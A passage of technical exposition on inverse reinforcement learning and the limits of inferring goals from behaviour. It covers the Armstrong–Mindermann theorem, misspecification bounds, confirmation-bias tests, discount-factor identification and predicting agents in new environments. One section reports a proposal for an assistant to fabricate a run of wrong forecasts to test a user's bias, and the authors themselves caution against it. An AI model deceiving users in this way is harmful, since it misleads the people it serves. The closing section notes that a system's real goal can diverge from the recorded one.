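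Davidson and colleagues suggest using their programs as a goal prior for this kind of inference, but they haven't tested it. Such a prior would be useful because the five most common building blocks, which can describe a simple throw into a bin, make up almost half of all uses. It would also be difficult because half of the 126 different building blocks appear only once, so a prior that concentrated on familiar games would miss much of what people invent. Their own model, which generates new games, has some trouble with unfamiliar ones. Raters found its games about as human-like as real ones when they resembled games people had made, but 1.4 points less human-like on a five-point scale when they didn't.

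Some goals may not fit a single program. Davidson and colleagues suggest representing a goal such as wanting to do well in school as a probability distribution over programs. One program might reward high marks, another understanding the material, and another pleasing a teacher. A student who studies every evening would fit all three, and might not know which she would choose if they conflicted.

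A scoring program can also leave out something that matters, as Ali's formula left out price. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of rewards for robots, warns that such a program can run exactly as written and still fail to capture the intended behaviour.

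## One policy, any utility function: the Armstrong–Mindermann result

In the mazes with keys and doors, the observer could recover an agent's goal from a failed plan because she had a good idea of how the agent planned. Suppose she didn't know how it planned, but knew everything it would do, even in states it never reaches. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the agent could then have any utility function. They also argue that preferring simple explanations, the usual remedy when too many theories fit, doesn't help.

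### Planners and compatible pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a utility function U and a planner p. The utility function assigns each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns any utility function into a policy, so p(U) is what someone with those utilities and that way of planning would do. The planner includes the person's foresight, biases and limits. A pair (p, U) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(U) = π.

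Suppose Leo, the man who locked himself out while fetching the post, does this every morning. In the hall, he can take his keys or leave them. If he takes them, he lets himself back in. If he leaves them, he is locked out on the step, where he can ring a locksmith or sit and wait. His policy is to leave the keys and ring the locksmith.

The natural explanation is that Leo dislikes being locked out but forgets about the lock until he is outside. Taking the keys has a utility of −0.1, ringing the locksmith −0.5 and sitting in the cold −1. His planner works properly apart from that one lapse, which makes leaving the keys behind seem harmless.

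But this is only one of many compatible pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any utility function U, some planner p gives p(U) = π. The proof takes two lines:

Let p be the planner that returns π whatever utility function it receives.

Then p(U) = π.

The theorem's second half is that any planner that can produce π does so for some utility function, which is true by definition. Leo's behaviour therefore rules out some planners but no utility functions.

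The observer learns nothing about Leo's goal if she treats all planners as equally likely. Leo has four possible policies, because he has two options in each of two states. If she considers every way of assigning policies to utility functions equally likely, his actual policy has probability 1/4 under each utility function, so Bayes' rule returns her goal prior unchanged. Watching him in other houses wouldn't help either, although observing more situations helped with some of the ambiguities in the choice between two bars, because a planner that ignores utilities can return whatever he does there too. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

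### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann build three compatible pairs, which they call degenerate, for any policy:

- The indifferent planner always returns π, and every utility is 0.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate utility. Whatever the agent does has a utility of 1, and everything else has 0.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate utility, and the utilities are those of the greedy pair with their signs reversed.

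The third pair is a double negative. If −p is the planner that reverses the sign of every utility before planning, then −p(−U) = p(U). The same trick works on any compatible pair, including the natural explanation of Leo's mornings. The table gives the utilities in five pairs and what someone who wanted to help Leo would do if they believed each one:

| Planner | Take keys | Leave keys | Ring locksmith | Sit and wait | Best help |
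|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets the lock | −0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Hand him his keys |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Let him carry on |
| Anti-greedy | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Hand him his keys |
| Forgets the lock, with signs reversed | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Hide his keys and phone |

All five pairs predict Leo's mornings perfectly, but they differ in which of his actions were mistakes. The indifferent Leo cannot make a mistake, the greedy Leo never makes one, and the anti-greedy Leo makes one at every step. The first pair is the only one under which leaving the keys is a mistake and ringing the locksmith is sensible.

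A helper who can't choose between these pairs also can't fall back on a cautious policy that is never far wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with a bound on regret, the gap between what a policy achieves and the best any policy could achieve. For any policy the helper follows, some utility function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. Everitt and colleagues proved the bound in 2017 for agents that see a corrupted version of their reward.

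One way to see this is to take the utility function U with the widest gap, M, between the best and worst policies. Under U, the helper's regret is the distance between its policy and the best one. Under −U, the best and worst policies change places, so the regret is the distance from the worst one. The two regrets add up to M, so at least one is M/2 or more, and the helper can't rule it out because Leo's behaviour is compatible with both U and −U. For example, suppose the helper can either hand Leo his keys or hide them, and each could have a utility anywhere from −1 to 1. Choosing either one could lead to a regret of 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other policy does better.

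A reviewer for the NIPS 2018 conference, which accepted the paper, thought this part took little work to adapt from Everitt and colleagues' result and that the claim about simplicity was the main novelty.

### Why short programs don't help

Scientists usually dismiss absurd theories that fit the data by choosing simpler ones. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post about the paper, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour one theory over the other, but general relativity is simpler. Either theory would give the right predictions, so the choice hardly matters in physics. It does matter which pair a helper acts on, because one would lead it to hand Leo his keys and another to hide them.

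Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. They show that a few short edits turn any compatible pair into a degenerate one:

```
var policy = planner(utility);     // any compatible pair

var indifferent = function(u) { return policy; };
var zero = function(state, action) { return 0; };

var greedy = function(u) {
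  return function(state) {
    return argMax(function(a) { return u(state, a); },
                  optionsAt(state));
  };
};
var asDone = function(state, action) {
  return policy(state) === action ? 1 : 0;
};

var negate = function(u) {
  return function(state, action) { return -u(state, action); };
};
var reversed = function(u) { return planner(negate(u)); };
```

`indifferent(zero)`, `greedy(asDone)` and `reversed(negate(utility))` all return the same policy as `planner(utility)`. The first line shows that adding a few characters to a program for any compatible pair gives a program for the policy. The next two blocks show that adding a few more characters to a program for the policy gives a program for a degenerate pair. So the degenerate pairs are at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair.

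Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. If we penalise slow programs, the indifferent pair still does well because it only has to run the policy. It also does well if we penalise only complicated utility functions, because its utility function is the simplest possible. If we penalise only complicated planners, the greedy pair does well. We could require the planner and the utility function to be about equally complicated, but a pair that is indifferent in half of the states and greedy in the rest could meet that requirement.

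### What the proof leaves open

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the natural explanation of Leo's mornings and every other pair takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if edits like those above never lengthen the shortest program by more than c. They prove that in such a language, the three degenerate pairs are at most c longer than the shortest compatible pair, and reversing both signs in any pair changes its length by at most c.

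How much this proves depends on c. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a program's probability, so a difference of 10 bits means odds of 1,024 to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann require only that c be "intuitively low enough", and the NIPS reviewer had asked for an upper limit on a similar constant in the submitted version. With the reversed pair, though, the observer would learn nothing about Leo from a small difference in length, which might depend on whether the language has a built-in command for finding the largest value or the smallest.

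The proofs also don't establish that the pair people would endorse is longer than the degenerate ones. Favouring shorter pairs would lead to the wrong answer if the endorsed pair is much longer, but only to a tie if it is equally short. Armstrong and Mindermann believe it is longer, but they call this a conjecture (Conjecture 9) and argue for it only informally.

Armstrong and Mindermann begin with how complicated human errors are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include the size of every such effect. By itself this doesn't support the conjecture, because the policy and the degenerate pairs already contain the same details.

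The conjecture holds only if the endorsed pair contains information that the policy lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence for this is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. If there were 1,000 independent questions of this kind, each with two defensible answers, specifying one set of answers would take 1,000 bits, and the simplicity prior would overwhelmingly favour the degenerate pairs. But the questions may not be independent, and a short principle that settled most of them would make the endorsed pair short too.

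Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding such a principle. They call this indicative but not a proof, which seems fair. The conjecture is plausible, but another NIPS reviewer had reason to complain that the submitted paper made strong claims about human behaviour with little evidence.

### Reversing the sign of α

The softmax agents in earlier sections can't imitate the indifferent planner, because they choose all actions with equal probability when every utility is 0. They can imitate the greedy pair if the utility of each action is the logarithm of its probability, as in one explanation of the visits to the two bars. They can also imitate the reversed agent if α, the noise parameter, can be negative.

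To see why, start at the last step, where the expected utility of an action is just U(s, a). The softmax rule depends on α × U(s, a), and (−α) × (−U(s, a)) is the same number, so the choice probabilities are the same. One step earlier, the reversed agent's expected utility is −U(s, a) plus the average of −EU_s'[a'] over the same later states and choices, which comes to −EU_s[a]. Multiplying by −α gives

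(−α) × (−EU_s[a]) = α × EU_s[a]

so the probabilities are the same here too. The argument repeats back to the first step, and (−α, −U) gives the same policy as (α, U).

Bob, who turned right towards the salad bar with probability 0.68, therefore has a reversed twin. The twin's utilities are −3 for salad, −2 for noodles and −1 for a donut, he gains 0.1 from the first step of walking, and his α is −1. At the corner he gives salad a weight of exp(3) and donuts a weight of exp(1), so he enters the salad bar 88% of the time, as Bob does. The corner is worth −2.76 to him, so turning right is worth −2.66 with the 0.1 included, compared with −1.9 for turning left. Because he usually chooses the worse option, he turns right with probability 0.68, the same as Bob.

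The Alice who gave in to the donut also has a twin. Discounting only multiplies her utilities by positive numbers, so the signs still cancel.

If an observer starts out thinking Bob is 100 times as likely as his twin, she will still think so after any number of dinners. Most agent programs avoid the problem by requiring α to be positive. This is sensible, since hardly anyone would believe in the twin, but it rules out the twin by assumption rather than evidence.

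Opposite goals can fit the same action even when both planners are ordinary. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a poker player has a full house, and only one hand could beat her. Her opponent is playing very confidently, and she calls. She may want to win the money and call because the odds strongly favour her. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and call because she takes his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. One utility function is exactly the negative of the other. An observer who sees only the call can't tell which is right. Her reasoning would show it, because she considers the cards in the first case and his manner in the second.

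### Shared assumptions

Even so, people seem able to infer what others want. Nobody who watched Leo would conclude that he loves being locked out, and people's judgements of others' goals often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but point out that their theorem applies to human observers too. Behaviour and simplicity together can't single out one explanation, so people who agree on one must share further assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The infants who expected a circle to take an efficient route to its goal may have been using one.

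An observer who built these assumptions into her program would probably explain Leo's behaviour as other people do. But this agreement would show only that people share the assumptions. If people assume that behaviour reflects desire more closely than it does, she will make the same error with the same confidence. People also agree least in cases involving bias, where she most needs their agreement. For instance, they split almost evenly over whether the walker who ate donuts twice preferred the café.

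### Slightly wrong planners

The observer could consider only a plausible family of planners, such as softmax agents with a positive α and some discounting. That would exclude most of the absurd pairs, so behaviour would again be evidence about utilities. But the real planner might not be in that family. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how wrong the assumed planner can be before the inferred utilities become unreliable.

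Skalse and Abate's results partly support the softmax rule. Suppose the real agent sometimes takes each action but, in every situation, takes the best one most often. An observer who assumes softmax will infer utilities that have the right best policy, even if the agent's errors follow some other pattern. For example, someone might choose their favourite of three meals 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, even if they like one of those much more than the other. The observer will identify the favourite but wrongly conclude that the other two are equally good. To get the whole ranking of policies right, she can be wrong only about the value of α, which Skalse and Abate assume is positive. An observer who assumes perfect choice has no guarantee if her assumption is wrong in any way.

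Leo doesn't meet the condition, because he leaves his keys behind every morning although taking them would be better. Alice doesn't either, because she enters the donut shop more often than she walks past it. So the guarantee covers random errors but not the systematic ones that make biased agents hard to interpret.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that assuming a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee nearly correct preferences. Skalse and Abate had expected in 2022 that it would. They measure the distance between utility functions on a scale from 0, when two functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. However small the error in the discount rate, the distance can reach about 0.5, which is typical of two unrelated functions.

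Suppose someone usually declines an outing because its utility to him is −1. His discount factor is 0.89, meaning he multiplies the utility of anything one step later by 0.89. An observer who thinks the factor is 0.90 could explain his refusal by a pleasure of 899 now and a pain of 1,000 at the next step, since 899 − 0.90 × 1,000 = −1. This explanation fits his behaviour perfectly, but with his real discount factor the same utilities give 899 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 9, so a helper who relied on them would urge him to go.

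An observer's wrong model of the world can have a similar effect. Ali's visits to the Fox revealed only the average utility of his evenings there, across nights with and without the band. An observer who is wrong about how often the band plays may therefore infer utilities that rank the wrong bar higher.

Small errors in the record of behaviour can also matter. With α at 1, someone who prefers the Fox to the Crown by 0.02 chooses the Fox 50.5% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.5% of the time. An error of one percentage point would reverse the inferred preference. This seems harmless here, because neither person cares much which bar they go to. Skalse and Abate prove that excluding utility functions below a certain overall size doesn't remove the problem, because large potential terms can make a utility function large without affecting any choice.

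These are worst cases, and a prior that favoured modest utilities would rule out a pleasure of 899 followed by a pain of 1,000. Skalse and Abate also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which a wrong planner could cause large errors in the inferred utilities, but the errors shrank as the planner became more accurate. So a restricted family may well work in practice, but the observer must then make assumptions about the utilities as well as the planner, and those assumptions mustn't exclude the person's real goal.

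### Modelling the mistakes

Even planners more realistic than the anti-greedy one can lead to opposite conclusions about what someone wants. A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes someone who drinks coffee and doesn't take heroin. One observer might conclude that he would rather drink less coffee but can't wake up without it. Another might conclude that he wants heroin and is making a mistake by not trying it, since he would act as if he wanted it once he had tried it. Both observers can predict his behaviour equally well.

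Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that deciding what counts as a mistake is the hard part of inferring goals. He considers a version of the problem that ought to be easy. The observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thinks even this version is wide open.

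His reason is that an accurate model of behaviour is enough only for imitation. A machine that predicted Leo perfectly and copied him would leave the keys behind too. To do better than Leo, it needs a model of his errors to determine which behaviour to copy and which to correct. Models are usually improved by making their predictions more accurate, but that can't provide this distinction, because Leo's mistakes are as much a part of his behaviour as his sensible choices. Christiano doubts that describing all the ways people fall short of their goals would be any easier than describing human behaviour completely. He also suspects that the most principled answer to the question of what the human brain optimises would be something like reproductive success, which isn't the kind of goal anyone hopes to infer.

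Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that the table doesn't determine the answer, and Christiano's argument is about how much someone would have to add to determine it. The amount probably depends on the task. A helper has to understand only one kind of mistake to stop Leo locking himself out. Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains where people are close to rational, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company.

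## A user with confirmation bias: what further evidence can settle

Nothing in Leo's behaviour showed which of his actions were mistakes. To find out, an observer needs either more data or more assumptions. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) examine both in *From Observation to Intervention*, using a model of a user who reasons correctly from evidence that she misperceives. They ask whether an AI system could tell her apart from a user who perceives the evidence correctly.

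### Good reasoning from distorted evidence

Suppose Mara opens one of several weather apps each morning. Each forecast is either right or wrong, and she wants only a right one. She counts each app's hits and misses and uses Bayes' rule to turn the counts into a belief about its accuracy. To choose an app, she randomly draws an accuracy for each one from her beliefs and opens the app with the highest draw. This rule, called Thompson sampling, makes her try uncertain apps now and then and settle on the best one as evidence builds up.

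The bias comes in between the outcome and the count:

```
var day = function(counts) {
  var app = highestDraw(counts);           // Thompson sampling
  var right = flip(accuracy[app]);
  var seen = perceive(right, expected(counts[app]));
  return addToCounts(counts, app, seen);   // Bayes' rule
};

// three versions of perceive
var unbiased = function(right, expectation) { return right; };
var fixedBias = function(right, expectation) {
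  return flip(right ? u : v);
};
var confirming = function(right, expectation) {
  return right ? true : flip(1 - Math.pow(1 - expectation, 2));
};
```

With a fixed bias, Mara counts a right forecast as a hit with probability u and a wrong one as a hit with probability v, whatever she thinks of the app. With confirmation bias, she counts every right forecast as a hit, but she excuses more misses the more she trusts the app, perhaps by deciding that a little drizzle still counts as dry. She registers a quarter of its misses if she expects it to be right half the time, but only one in a hundred if she expects it to be right 90% of the time.

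This bias reinforces itself. Suppose Mara starts with two hits and one miss for an app that is actually right half the time. She expects it to be right 67% of the time, so she registers only one in nine of its actual misses. After ten more apparent hits, she registers only one in 169. If she used only this app forever, there would be about an 82% chance that she never registered another miss.

Biechy and colleagues prove that such a user has a nonzero chance of getting permanently stuck on an inferior option if she starts with enough doubt about the alternatives. In their simulation with four options, the biased user's shortfall from the best option over 1,000 rounds was 17 times an unbiased user's. In 1,824 of 4,000 runs, she got stuck on the option she had favoured at the start. Her starting beliefs made this likely, though, because she expected 67% from that option and only 25% from each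 of the others, one of which delivered 80%.

### Biased, or in a different world

Now suppose an AI assistant sees which app Mara opens each day but not whether the forecasts were right. If her bias is fixed, an app with real accuracy μ looks to her like an app with accuracy

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

With u at 0.75 and v at 0.15, apps that are right 60% and 20% of the time seem to Mara to be right 51% and 27% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that each sequence of choices is as likely from this Mara as from an unbiased one whose apps really are right 51% and 27% of the time.

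The proof goes day by day. Both Maras start with the same beliefs, so they have the same chance of opening each app. Whichever app they open, they have the same chance of counting a hit. Their beliefs the next morning therefore follow the same distribution, and the same reasoning applies to every later morning. If the assistant starts by thinking that bias is as likely as not, it will still think so after any number of mornings.

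The same proof implies that asking Mara wouldn't help. The two Maras hold the same beliefs with the same probabilities, so they would give the same answers about how accurate each app is and how sure they are.

In simulations of up to 800 choices, two machine-learning classifiers, the small language model Qwen3-4B, and the best possible decision rule all identified the biased user about 50% of the time, no better than chance. These results check the calculation more than they add new evidence, since the theorem rules out any other outcome.

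The theorem depends on the assistant not knowing how accurate the apps are. If it compared their past forecasts with weather records, it could tell 60% accuracy from 51%. In the simulations, an observer who also saw the true outcomes moved towards the right answer. Biechy and colleagues exclude this information because a deployed system often wouldn't have it, but it would be the obvious thing to check for weather apps.

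The confusion is also less harmful than it sounds, because whenever u is larger than v, the more accurate app also seems more accurate to Mara, so she still tends to settle on the best one. The order reverses only if she is more likely to count a miss as a hit than to count a hit as a hit. With u at 0.3 and v at 0.8, an app that is right 80% of the time seems right 40% of the time, and one that is right 60% of the time seems right 50%. Few people are likely to be biased in this way. Confirmation bias is more plausible and can do lasting damage, but nobody has yet proved whether observation alone can reveal it.

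### Forcing a run of misses

Biechy and colleagues propose changing the rewards and watching how the user responds. The assistant makes Mara's favourite app wrong several days in a row. She loses faith in it if she is unbiased, but explains the misses away and keeps using it if she has confirmation bias.

In the main simulation, the favourite starts with five hits and one miss, so the user, Mara, expects it to hit 83% of the time, compared with 33% and 38% for the two alternatives. After 16 forced misses, an unbiased Mara would expect only 23% from her favourite and would usually have switched to an alternative. A biased Mara who registered none of the misses would expect 95%. The assistant can then tell from her next choice whether she is biased, with 95% accuracy, although the proven guarantee requires 260 misses.

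This version also forces Mara to keep opening the app. In a gentler version, the assistant interferes only when she chooses to open it. That takes 27 rounds, but an unbiased user experiences fewer forced misses, an average of 9.6 instead of 16.1.

The simulated bias was extreme, since this user would initially register only about one miss in 3,600. The test also worked on milder biases that the theorem doesn't cover. When the user initially registered one miss in twelve, the forced version took 18 rounds and the gentler one 34. When she registered one in nine, the forced version took 24 rounds, and the gentler one didn't reach the same accuracy within 600 rounds.

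Whether the method works depends on the kind of bias:

| Bias | Watching choices | Forcing misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, v = 0 | Cannot reveal it | Cannot reveal it |
| Fixed, v above 0 | Cannot reveal it | Can affect the two users differently, but no guarantee is known |
| Confirmation bias | Unknown | Reveals it if the bias is strong and the user is already confident |

When v is 0, Mara overlooks some hits but registers every miss. Forced misses then look the same to her as to an unbiased user, so they don't reveal her bias. Forced hits should work better, because she would overlook some of them. When v is 0.4, she counts 40% of the forced misses as hits while an unbiased user counts none, so their beliefs diverge. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would identify this kind of bias reliably, so they don't prove, for any single bias, both that watching fails and that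 forced misses succeed.

The test also assumes that the assistant knows how firmly Mara believed in the app beforehand. Suppose she is unbiased but has counted 500 hits and 100 misses over years of use. She too expects a hit rate of 83%, but 16 more misses lower this only to 81%. She would sensibly keep using the app, and the test would wrongly classify her as biased. It would also misclassify her if she kept opening the app because she liked its design. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that habits, changing goals and other things missing from their model could explain real choices.

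The researchers haven't tried the test on people. When they gave Qwen3-4B the record of choices and forced failures, its yes-or-no verdicts were at best 68% accurate, although its confidence scores separated the two types much better. They think that 16 failures in a row would make a real user lose trust, and that systems should never fabricate outcomes. They would allow tests only with consent, where little is at stake and users can verify the evidence that contradicts their beliefs.

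### Other data: response times and delayed rewards

Some useful data require no interference. One kind is how long a choice takes. In a standard model of decisions, evidence for the two options builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold. If d is the difference in utility, h is the threshold and the fluctuations have a strength of 1, then

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2hd))

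average time = (h / d) × tanh(hd)

The choice probability depends only on the product of h and d, just as Ali's choice of bar depended only on α times the utility difference. The decision time depends on h and d differently. Ali would go to the Fox 73% of the time whether d is 1 and h is 0.5 or d is 0.5 and h is 1, but he would take four times as long to decide in the second case. An observer who timed him could therefore distinguish a hasty Ali with a strong preference from a careful Ali with a weak one.

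People make similar inferences. *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences based on response times* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) found that participants inferred a stronger preference when someone chose faster. Participants also considered whether the person was being careful or careless.

The observer has to assume that the fluctuations are equally strong for everyone she compares, and that a choice was slow because it was hard, not because the person was interrupted. Timing wouldn't expose Mara's fixed bias either, because Mara and her unbiased counterpart hold the same beliefs and would hesitate equally.

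Changes that affect only the future provide the useful data on discounting. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, start from a result much like the impossibility theorem for planners. Once the utility of one option is fixed, every discount factor from 0 up to 1 can fit the recorded choices perfectly with some set of utilities. Economists often just assume a value such as 0.95.

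The alternative is an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some variable changes later utility but not present utility. Abbring and Daljord mention a study of textbooks whose resale price affects how much a student gets back later but not how useful the book is now. Suppose a higher resale price adds 2 units to a student's utility next term. With α at 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, this adds 1 to the log-odds of buying, so a student who would have bought the book half the time buys it 73% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, she buys it 86% of the time.

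Abbring and Daljord prove that one such restriction generally narrows the discount factor to a finite list of values, if we exclude values very close to 1. Many economists have thought that it leaves only one. For example, suppose a change makes an option 1 unit better a step from now and 1 unit worse two steps from now. With a discount factor of δ, the option's value changes by δ − δ². If the log-odds of choosing it rise by 0.21, then δ could be 0.3 or 0.7. A second restriction may rule one of these out. In some problems, such as deciding when to stop or when to replace a machine, one restriction is enough.

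Evidence can also refute these restrictions, which is an advantage over assuming 0.95. In the example, δ − δ² never exceeds 0.25, so a rise of 0.4 would show that the restriction was wrong.

Present bias takes more evidence to identify because it adds a second unknown, an extra discount on everything that isn't immediate. According to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), at least two exclusion restrictions are needed. Another unknown would be whether the person foresees her own changes of mind, as Beth did and Alice didn't. Experts with different planning horizons are another source of data. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that observing such experts identifies both their utilities and their discount factors.

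### Other assumptions: utilities, biases and learning

Sometimes an observer can't get more data and has to assume more about the agent. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) does this for discounting by restricting the shape of the utility function. An observer can also assume the utilities and infer something else, such as beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of tennis players in which Anderson and colleagues set the utility of winning a game to 1 and losing it to 0. With these utilities and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could use where each player chose to serve to infer what that player believed about their chances. In the example of the student who walked round the building, both the utilities and the beliefs were unknown.

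In 2019, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn an agent's biases from data, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They trained a neural network to model the planner of simulated agents. Since any utilities can explain the agent's behavior given a suitable planner, they still had to assume either that they knew the utilities in some tasks or that the agent was close to optimal. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning.

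Later researchers continued to learn people's errors from data. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) cite examples up to 2022 and note that they all assume the person's policy stays the same. They instead study an agent that is still finding out what it likes, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers, and compare two assumptions about how it learns.

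The weaker assumption is that the agent has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as the agent by guessing that its latest choice is its favourite, but she can't learn how much it likes anything else. A viewer who watches a thriller every night has no regret whether he loves thrillers and gets nothing from other films or likes every kind equally. Any method of estimating his utilities must be badly wrong in at least one of these cases, however long the record of his choices.

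The stronger assumption is that the agent always follows the softmax rule, using estimates of its utilities that become accurate over time. The observer can then infer differences in utility from how often the agent chooses each option, as with Ali's bars. The agent's early mistakes distort the observer's estimates but gradually matter less. If the viewer spent his first 20 evenings on westerns and then chose them 10% of the time, they would make up 28% of the record after 100 evenings and 12% after 1,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this to bound the observer's error, and the average error shrinks towards zero if the agent learns fast enough.

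This requires the observer to know α and fix the sum of the utilities by convention. The bound is loose when the agent rarely chooses some option. The assumptions about losses and estimates don't fit Mara once confirmation bias has trapped her with a bad app, because her losses keep growing at the same rate and her estimates never become accurate.

### A known goal in a new environment

An observer who knows all of an agent's utilities may still be unable to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that the observer knows the utility of every outcome. They also assume that the agent always maximises its expected utility and correctly predicts the results of its actions in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer doesn't know the agent's world model, meaning its beliefs about what causes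 what.

In their example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Patients come in five equally common types, two of which have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 helps both of these types, while treatment 0 helps only one. Each treatment helps one of the other three types. A doctor then wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure.

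Nobody has seen how the last three types respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is good. Under one world model, treatment 1 would now help four types and treatment 0 only one. Under another, treatment 0 would help four and treatment 1 two. Both models fit everything the observer has seen, but they lead to opposite choices.

The observations narrow treatment 1's advantage in average utility to between (1 − 3)/5 = −0.4 and (1 + 3)/5 = 0.8. Treatment 1 starts with a lead of one type, and each treatment could help anywhere from none to all of the other three. If four of the five types had already had good blood pressure, and treatment 1 had helped all four and treatment 0 none, treatment 1's advantage would be at least (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. The observer could then be sure that the system wouldn't choose treatment 0.

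Bellot and colleagues give exact conditions for ruling out an action in this way, and prove that watching the agent in several environments can tighten the bounds. But if the agent knows that the environment has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any action.

The bounds also widen if the system's real goal differs from the utility the observer records. If the system's own measure of health agrees with the recorded one in at least 90% of the cases recorded as healthy, treatment 1 could be worse than treatment 0 by as much as 0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, treatment 1 could be worse by 1, the largest possible difference, and the system's past prescriptions don't narrow the bounds at all.
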